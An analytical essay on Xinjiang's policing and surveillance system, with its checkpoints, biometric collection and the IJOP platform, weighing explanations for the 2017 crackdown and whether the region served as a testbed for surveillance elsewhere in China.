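According to ChinaFile, the crucial difference between Xinjiang and the rest of China is who the targets are. For example, in 2017 Vera Zhou, a Hui Muslim student at the University of Washington, visited Kuytun, a city near Shawan, and used a virtual private network to reach websites such as a university Gmail account. For a Muslim, this could count as a sign of religious extremism. The police noticed and held Zhou for several months in a cell with 11 other Muslim women, without formal legal proceedings. The "re-education" included elementary Chinese, although Chinese is generally the Hui's first language.

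After being released, Zhou wasn't allowed to leave the neighborhood without permission. Zhou could pass as Han in person, but official documents showed otherwise, so Zhou usually claimed to have left the ID card at home and posed as a wealthy Han student. In 2019 Zhou forgot to do this at a shopping mall, and a face scanner set off an alarm. The neighborhood office let Zhou off with a warning, and Zhou returned to Seattle that September.

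Such scanners are part of a dense system of checkpoints. Xinjiang has more than 7,700 convenience police stations, which are small street posts that otherwise exist only in Tibet. It also has thousands of places where people must have their face or phone scanned. *Perspectives; Navigating Xinjiang's security checkpoints* describes a visit on which it was impossible in some areas to walk more than a couple of hundred meters without meeting a checkpoint. In the same account, guards waved Han Chinese and obvious foreigners through and seemed to check only people who looked Uyghur. Byler told ChinaFile that such checkpoints don't exist elsewhere in China, "at least not to the same extent".

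The authorities also took biometric data from nearly every resident in what they called a public health initiative. Human Rights Watch says it covered people aged 12 to 65. Police elsewhere in China collect such data too, but police in Xinjiang can compare a face on camera with high-quality images of almost every resident. Shawan's police planned to use their system to track "detainees and people undergoing education transformation", which directly links the cameras to the camps.

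Xinjiang's policing seems to differ from the rest of China's in kind, because belonging to a Muslim group there changes how the police interpret ordinary behavior, and the result can be detention outside the courts. In Shandong, by contrast, a petitioner or drug user is usually on a list because of something that person did. Ethnicity alone didn't decide who went to a camp in Xinjiang, and the police singled out only a small share of the Uyghurs who had used the app Zapya. But ethnicity did decide whose use of an ordinary app made them worth screening. Other differences are of degree. Every police force in China keeps lists of key persons, but Xinjiang's are very long. Uyghurs are also in prison at about six times the national rate, according to *Digital Turban-Head* (2023).

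Han residents also face the pressure, according to Byler. In Shawan, police detained a resident surnamed Hu for 15 days for complaining in private messages about having to stop for their night patrols.

### Why Xinjiang?

Beijing describes its approach in Xinjiang as "preventive counterterrorism". New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* explains the official case that the state detects early signs of radicalization and educates people before they attack anyone. Uyghur attackers had driven into a crowd in Beijing's Tiananmen Square in October 2013, and others had killed dozens of people at a railway station in the south-western city of Kunming in March 2014. The Chinese authorities have told the United Nations that some of the people they detained had taken part in extremist activities "not serious enough to constitute a crime".

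Human Rights Watch replies that many of the behaviors the IJOP flags have no clear link to terrorism. This is a strong objection to the method but weaker evidence of the motive, since a government can sincerely fear terrorism and still look for signs of it in irrelevant behavior.

Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020), in *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*, think the Party's fear of terrorism was at least partly sincere. Repression escalated sharply in spring 2017, even though reported violence had fallen and officials had been saying that their strategy worked. They attribute the escalation to a change in how the Party saw the threat. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghurs had a dozen or so known contacts with foreign militant groups, and by some estimates up to 5,000 Uyghurs were fighting in the Middle East. Officials had also come to think of extremism as a virus that could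 infect people without symptoms, so they wanted to "inoculate" the whole population. Greitens, Lee and Yazici don't defend the policy. They consider the original threat very low and believe that Beijing also uses talk of terrorism to deflect criticism.

*Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a reply to the longer journal article by Greitens and colleagues, points out a problem with the dates. Greitens and colleagues quote Xi Jinping, China's leader, on the danger of fighters returning from Syria and Afghanistan, but Xi said this in the spring of 2014, before the contacts that supposedly changed Beijing's mind and about three years before the escalation. The quotation shows that Xi was worried but doesn't explain why the crackdown came in 2017. Chen Quanguo's arrival as Party secretary in August 2016 fits the timing at least as well. In the longer article, Greitens and colleagues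 say that nobody can know whether Chen designed the policy or carried it out, and the reply points out that the same uncertainty applies to their own explanation.

Their account also doesn't easily explain the rest of the campaign, which included destroying mosques and graves, keeping the Uyghur language out of schools and encouraging marriages between Han men and Uyghur women. The reply suggests another explanation, cultural genocide, meaning an attempt to end the Uyghurs' existence as a people. It concedes that theories of genocide don't explain the timing either, and that the available evidence isn't enough to establish Beijing's motives.

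James Leibold, a scholar of China's ethnic policy, looks for the cause in the Party leaders' broader fears. He argues in *The Spectre of Insecurity* that they had an irrational fear of instability and of the country breaking up, and had concluded that accommodating ethnic differences had failed. If they saw difference itself as the danger, it would make sense for them to use surveillance to sort people by ethnicity. Roche and Leibold (2022), in *State Racism and Surveillance in Xinjiang (People's Republic of China)*, use leaked police files from Urumqi to study how surveillance there also marks people out as members of a race. This kind of sorting fits the checkpoints well, but it doesn't by itself explain what the state wants to do with people once the police have divided them.

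Social engineering is a better explanation for why detainees spent their days singing patriotic songs and writing reports on their thoughts. Kam and Clarke (2021) make this case in *Securitization, Surveillance and 'De-extremization' in Xinjiang*. They see the cameras and databases as additions to Maoist methods such as mass mobilization and face-to-face monitoring. In their view, these additions let the state move from propaganda for everyone to "drip-irrigation" re-education of selected individuals. They also count Xi's rise, Chen's appointment and China's weak liberal tradition as causes, and an account with so many causes is hard to refute.

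*Imprisoning the open air* (Byler 2019) traces part of the policy to counterinsurgency, the American approach to fighting guerrillas in Iraq and Afghanistan. That approach called for knowing everything about a population, removing the insurgents and then winning over everyone else. Chinese police academics studied it and Israel's version of it. In mid-2016 two of them proposed launching "preemptive strikes" against high-risk groups, controlling people against whom there was too little evidence, and gathering intelligence among the general population. That November, two academics at a Xinjiang police academy called for a "Xinjiang mode" that would also bring about the "deep fusion" of Muslims into Chinese culture.

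The articles closely resemble what followed, but Byler doesn't show that Chen or the police took their plans from them. The Xinjiang police published notices for the IJOP in August 2016, before the second article appeared. Xinjiang had no organized armed insurgency, so counterinsurgency theory alone can't explain why officials thought it applied there.

Byler's *From Xinjiang to Mississippi* adds profit to the explanation. It describes "terror capitalism", in which companies and the state gain from people's data and unfree labor. The Shawan contract shows that companies made money in Xinjiang, but suppliers also make money from police surveillance in Guangdong. Of these factors, then, only unfree labor helps to explain why Xinjiang is different.

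The political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the workings of surveillance across China more to manpower than to technology. A good deal of evidence from Xinjiang supports this. In early 2017 the region hired 90,000 police assistants, mostly without police academy training, to stop people, inspect phones and watch the scanners. Two years later Shawan's police still needed to "debug" their system so that staff wouldn't have to check legal residents by hand. Manpower explains how Xinjiang's police could act on so many alerts, but it doesn't explain why the state wanted them to.

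Shawan is a useful test of these explanations because Byler found no history of violence there. Only about 9,500 of its 72,000 minority residents are Uyghurs. In 2019, a large new building, probably a detention facility, went up on the edge of town. An architect estimated that it could hold 7,000 to 20,000 people, or roughly 15 to 40 percent of the county's Muslim adults. It may be partly empty or hold people from other counties. Even so, a threat from Uyghurs with foreign militant contacts is a poor explanation for so much capacity there, unless officials really believed that all Muslims were susceptible to extremism. A project to remake the Muslim population explains it more easily, though timing is still the hardest thing for any of these explanations to account for.

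### The four-region study and the missing comparison

In *Monitoring the Frontier*, C4ADS's study of Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, Kondi found that police in all four regions were buying biometric equipment that uses AI. The Party's list of "Five Poisons" names the groups it considers existential threats, including Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists. Mongols aren't on the list, but surveillance in Inner Mongolia is still extensive, which supports the view that the tools spread well beyond the state's declared enemies.

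The study is less useful for comparing amounts. According to Introvigne (2026) in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms and flagged contracts that contained at least two, because a single term like "big data" could appear in an order for school computers. Kondi calls public security bureaus the main buyers of surveillance equipment, but in Xinjiang they were the named buyers in only 55 of the 368 flagged contracts, or 15 percent. C4ADS describes comparisons between regions as "indicative rather than definitive", since governments may not publish the most sensitive contracts.

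The records also cover different periods. According to Tatlow and Feng, those from Inner Mongolia go back to December 2013, while those from the Xinjiang government begin only in September 2020, years after the mass detentions started. ChinaFile's collection covers the earlier years but has very few notices from Xinjiang, probably because officials there deleted or never posted them.

C4ADS also left out provinces such as Guangdong and Henan. Searching those provinces' records for the same 165 terms would allow a better comparison, but it would still miss any records that Xinjiang's officials have deleted from the years when they built the system.

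## Was Xinjiang a testbed for the rest of China?

Xinjiang was a testbed in some senses. Companies used it to develop and show off products that they also offered to police elsewhere, and Ningxia, a region with a large Hui Muslim population, set out to learn from its policing. But there is little evidence that the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) planned Xinjiang as a pilot for the whole country, and several of the tools Xinjiang's police use came from other places. Some people also use "testbed" to predict that police will eventually treat the rest of China as they treat Xinjiang. These are four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

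### The phone scanners

Much of the case that Xinjiang was a testbed rests on *From laboratory in far west, China’s surveillance state spreads quietly*, a Reuters investigation from August 2018. It opens with Filip Liu, a software developer from Beijing. Police in Urumqi pulled him aside as he got off a bus, connected his iPhone to a handheld device and told him they were looking for "illegal information". Such devices can break into a phone and extract its contacts, photos, emails and social media posts.

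Reuters collected procurement documents from 171 police stations that had sought scanners since the beginning of 2016. The stations were in 32 of the 33 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities that Reuters counts. The usual count is 31, so the list probably includes some other units. The budgets and purchases came to more than 129 million yuan (US$19 million) and grew faster in 2017 and 2018. Two Shanghai districts budgeted about 600,000 yuan each.

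Two officials at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of whom had worked on police projects in Xinjiang, also told Reuters that the authorities test surveillance techniques there before rolling them out in other provinces. One official gave camera systems, database software and phone scanners as examples, and added that a tested technology is cheaper and easier to deploy elsewhere "even if it is not the original plan". This official therefore didn't think that testing was always the purpose.

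The testimony deserves some weight because one of the officials had direct experience. But both were anonymous, neither worked for the police ministry, and the article gives no dates or product names for the trials.

The procurement figures don't show that Xinjiang came first either. That would require knowing when police there and elsewhere started using scanners, but the data give only the year each province began buying them. If Xinjiang had bought its first scanner in March 2016 and Guangdong in May, or the other way round, both would appear as buyers "since 2016". Even a two-month lead would have left little time for a trial. Almost every province asked for the same device within about two and a half years, and the simplest explanation is that they were all buying from the same national market.

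The scanners weren't new either. Police in the United States use similar ones, and the machine that engineers in Beijing demonstrated to Reuters came from Cellebrite, an Israeli company. Xinjiang's innovation may have been to scan the phones of ordinary people in the street. Reuters saw no scanners during checks at Beijing's stations or around Tiananmen Square, although an officer at the main railway station said police could get them when needed. By 2018, the equipment had spread much further than its use on passers-by.

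### Where the tools came from

The official's other two examples, Skynet and the Police Cloud, have older origins outside Xinjiang. Skynet, the national camera campaign, began in 2005. The ministry ordered Police Clouds in 2015, and the eastern tenders that Human Rights Watch studied date from 2015 to September 2017. Shandong and Jiangsu, on the east coast, claimed to have some of the most established Police Clouds in the country, so the ministry could have looked there to see how pooled police data worked in practice.

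Chen Quanguo brought other methods from Tibet, which he ran for five years before becoming Xinjiang's Party secretary in August 2016. According to Adrian Zenz and James Leibold's *Chen Quanguo* (China Brief, 2017), he began introducing convenience police stations within two months of taking over in Tibet in August 2011. A year later Lhasa, the capital, had 161 of them, no more than 500 meters apart, and by 2016 Tibet had over 700. In Xinjiang he built roughly 7,500 in about a year.

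Xinjiang has seven times as many people as Tibet, so the difference in density was much smaller than these totals suggest. It had 323 stations per million residents, compared with Tibet's 216. (Zenz and Leibold print these rates as per 100,000, but their own totals only fit a rate per million.)

Re-education has a precedent in Tibet too. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, the authorities there detained hundreds of Tibetans for re-education in 2012 after they came back from hearing the Dalai Lama teach in India. The operation was far smaller than Xinjiang's camps and targeted people who had made that trip.

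| Component | First known place and date | Does it support the testbed claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid management | Beijing, 2004 | No. Tibet and Xinjiang adopted it later |
| Convenience police stations | Lhasa, 2011 | No. Xinjiang took them from Tibet, though Qinghai may then have copied Xinjiang |
| Police Cloud | National order, 2015 | No. Eastern provinces were among the early builders |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, procurement notices from August 2016 | Yes. Yinchuan, in Ningxia, had a system of the same name by January 2020 |
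| Phone scanners | Unknown. Police across China sought them from early 2016 | Neither way |
| QR codes on homes | Xinjiang, date unknown | Yes, weakly. A Tibetan area of Sichuan adopted them later |

The IJOP is the only major component that clearly started in Xinjiang, and even its basic idea of pooling data wasn't original. Chen probably didn't bring it from Tibet, because in March 2016, five months before he arrived in Xinjiang, CETC, the military contractor that built it, announced its contract for a program to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch links that contract to the IJOP, though the announcement may have covered other work as well.

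There are two main accounts of how surveillance tools spread. Human Rights Watch describes Xinjiang as one of several clusters of surveillance companies, each serving nearby local governments, with ideas passing between the clusters. Big events outside Xinjiang also give the authorities a reason to buy new systems, as the G20 summit in the eastern city of Hangzhou did in 2016. Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* instead repeats a common view that the tools were first tried in Tibet and then used on a larger scale in Xinjiang, and adds that they later spread to Hong Kong and Inner Mongolia.

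Kondi's sequence fits the police stations very well. It doesn't fit the software, for which there is no known Tibetan prototype, or grid management, which started in Beijing. Kondi's records from Xinjiang also start too late to establish what came first. The idea of several clusters fits the dates better, but almost any pattern of adoption would fit it.

### Did the ministry plan a pilot?

Chinese officials often run pilot programs and don't usually hide them. Grid management started as a trial in selected cities, and Sharp Eyes had model cities. But no order making Xinjiang a pilot for national policing seems to have surfaced.

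The nearest thing to an official statement that Xinjiang was a testbed is a secret speech by Zhao Kezhi, then Minister of Public Security, who toured Xinjiang in June 2018. *Speech Given While Listening to the Report on Public Security* (2018) is part of the Xinjiang Police Files, which were leaked from the region's police. Zhao listed ten things that Xinjiang had done well, and the sixth was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). He claimed that Xinjiang had destroyed 99.9 percent of dangerous terrorist gangs before they could act, and said that this work had "provided experience" for police across the country in using big data and building "intelligent policing".

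This is good evidence that Zhao, the head of the ministry, saw lessons in Xinjiang for other forces. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to use the region as a testbed, because he was praising the platform almost two years after the first procurement notices. The national push for "smart policing" had also begun by 2017, according to NetAskari, so Xinjiang's experience fed into an existing policy. In most of the speech, Zhao treats the region as an exception that needs extra guards, prisons and money. He promised full support for requests for help on the principle that "special matters need to be handled in special ways".

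The national laboratory that opened in Urumqi on July 21, 2017 is a better candidate for deliberate experimentation. According to China Daily's *National engineering laboratory opens in UHDZ* (2017), the central planning agency approved it that January as one of the year's 19 national engineering laboratories. It studies how to use big data to detect and prevent threats to public safety. CETC's president said that it would promote the use of big data for security nationwide.

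CETC set up the laboratory with an investigation unit of the Xinjiang police and researchers from the ministry's police university. It gave its first grants to 16 recipients, and a deputy chief of Xinjiang's police co-chaired the panel that assessed them. Human Rights Watch concluded from the list of topics that the police were working toward "reality mining", which uses data from phones and checkpoints to study whom people talk to, where they go and what they do. The apparent aim was to predict everyday life and resistance.

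So the central government did pay attention to Xinjiang as a place for police research and expected the results to be useful elsewhere. But the laboratory opened eleven months after the first notices for the IJOP, so the platform can't have begun there. It is also unclear whether any of the 16 projects produced anything that police in another province now use.

### Did companies prove their products there?

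The evidence is stronger for companies than for the ministry, and much of it concerns CETC. In late 2017 the company demonstrated its Kashgar system at an industry fair in Wuzhen, in the eastern province of Zhejiang. A reporter for The New York Times saw a wall-sized map of Kashgar with icons for police stations, checkpoints and recent incidents. The system drew on databases with 68 billion records.

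The following year CETC announced that Zhejiang and Guangdong had been testing the system it used in Xinjiang, "laying a robust foundation for a nationwide rollout". It also agreed to supply police in Shenzhen, in Guangdong, with a similar command center system. This is the clearest known case of a company taking a product from Xinjiang to richer provinces. But the claim about a nationwide rollout comes from the company selling the system, and the tests don't show that either province adopted it. CETC's work in Xinjiang evidently hadn't settled whether the system would suit Zhejiang and Guangdong, since it still had to be tested there.

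Other companies had similar opportunities. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State* describes a security trade fair in Urumqi that drew 650 companies. It also reports that the regional police helped set up a video laboratory where police could test software that analyzes camera footage. Another supplier, Landasoft, publicly markets a big-data system called iTap. The news site The Intercept obtained a 52-gigabyte police database from Urumqi that appears to run on iTap. The marketing doesn't show that anyone outside Xinjiang bought the system, but being used by police in Urumqi would presumably help Landasoft sell it.

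These products didn't always work well. A technician who had maintained police computers in Xinjiang told The New York Times that surveillance centers needed hundreds of workers to watch the cameras, and that police outside the cities often couldn't operate the more advanced systems. A study in a journal linked to the MPS found that even the best facial recognition could be less than 20 percent accurate in some cases. Xinjiang may have been more useful to companies as a place to show their products than to test them, since visiting police chiefs would see the wall-sized map but probably wouldn't learn how often the systems made mistakes.

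### Did other provinces copy Xinjiang?

Many police officers visited Xinjiang to study its policing. Wong (2018), in *China Applies Xinjiang's Policing Lessons to Other Muslim Areas*, reports study tours from as far away as Shanghai and Hong Kong. The MPS also sent officers from across China to Xinjiang for 90 days to train local police and trade tactics, so ideas moved in both directions. Some of what the visitors learned had little to do with surveillance. One officer from Kunshan, near Shanghai, came back with techniques for fighting with shields and forked poles.

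In November 2018 Ningxia's security chief, Zhang Yunsheng, toured Xinjiang's counterterrorism center and police bureaus that used big data, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Ningxia to 'Learn From' Xinjiang's Anti-Terror Campaign*. The two regions also signed a cooperation agreement, and Zhang said Xinjiang's progress was worth learning from. In Ningxia's Zhongning county, Wong visited a pilot police station inside a housing compound, where six officers mediated disputes and had access to the county's street cameras. By January 2020 CETC had built the IJOP system in Yinchuan, Ningxia's capital.

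This is the best example of copying, because Xinjiang came first, the officials stated their intention and the same company supplied both places. It still isn't known how Yinchuan's police use the system. The agreement also covered the management of Xinjiang residents studying in Ningxia, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018*. When Radio Free Asia called Ningxia's Islamic association a few days after the agreement, a member hadn't heard of any new measures against Muslims.

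Qinghai, which borders Xinjiang, is a less certain case. Its police visited a convenience police station and a re-education camp in Xinjiang, and in November 2018 police in the city of Golmud said they were starting to build 13 convenience stations of their own. But two years later ChinaFile wrote that such stations appeared only in Xinjiang and Tibet. Golmud may have dropped the plan or given the stations another name, or ChinaFile may have missed a small local project.

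The International Campaign for Tibet describes a feedback loop in which measures from Tibet moved to Xinjiang and newer ones from Xinjiang moved to Tibetan areas. Its main example of the latter is the QR code. Officials in Xinjiang put QR codes on Uyghurs' front doors and could scan them to see who lived there. Similar codes later appeared on homes in Kardze, a Tibetan area of Sichuan, where state media said they were for poverty relief. The Kardze codes could serve both poverty relief and surveillance, but QR codes are so common in China that resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying.

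It is even less certain that Tibet's police data platform derives from the IJOP. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024) uses procurement notices to describe the "Tibet Underworld Criminal Integrated Intelligence Application Platform", which combines data from the region's existing police systems in one Oracle database. Turquoise Roof sees clear parallels with Xinjiang, including the use of phone scanners at checkpoints, but acknowledges that the systems may differ. In 2015 the ministry had told every province to pool its police data, so Tibet would have had a reason to build such a platform even without the IJOP.

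Pandemic controls are even weaker evidence that Xinjiang was a testbed. ChinaFile observed in 2020 that lockdowns, contact tracing and health checks had strengthened officials' desire to monitor people. This helps explain why surveillance grew but doesn't connect the controls to Xinjiang.

### Is Xinjiang a forecast?

Human Rights Watch warned in 2019 that Xinjiang's "new totalitarianism" pointed to a dystopia that other governments were likely to imitate. It was as concerned about other countries as about other Chinese provinces. Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, was more specific. He told Wong that he expected the authorities to extend such measures to one group after another, perhaps starting with Christians and democracy activists in Hong Kong.

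ChinaFile doubts that Xinjiang foreshadows the rest of the country, because the government hasn't decided that other regions' populations need such intense scrutiny. The political scientist Dali Yang told Wong that many of Xinjiang's methods are also expensive and hard to reproduce. In 2019, for example, Yengisar, a county in Kashgar prefecture, reported a "huge shortfall" from security spending and about 1 billion yuan (150 million US dollars) in previously undeclared debt.

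Cost is probably the weaker of these two reasons. Cameras and software get cheaper, and Beijing has paid for security in places that couldn't afford it. But anyone making a forecast based on Xinjiang has to explain why officials would treat the Han majority, or even most other minorities, as suspects from birth. Minzner's version comes closest, since it assumes only one new target at a time. It fits Ningxia and the Tibetan areas fairly well, but not Guangdong, where police may have tested the same software. By 2019, no other region had taken biometric data from its entire population on Xinjiang's scale.

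In *Hardwired Repression*, published in May 2026, Kondi still calls Xinjiang a "laboratory", citing records from 2024 and 2025 that show the region digitizing its hospitals, schools, courts and offices. The records show how far digitization has gone in Xinjiang, but without dates from other provinces, they can't show that it happened there first.

Kondi also reports that the authorities gradually closed the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved toward a more dispersed system of forced labor. Anyone forecasting from Xinjiang therefore needs to specify whether they mean the region as it was in 2017 or as it is today.

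Xinjiang seems to be following the rest of the country in building data centers. Beijing's 2022 data center plan named eight hubs, including Ningxia, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, but not Xinjiang or Tibet. The authorities in Xinjiang and Tibet still drew on the plan when they built their own data centers.
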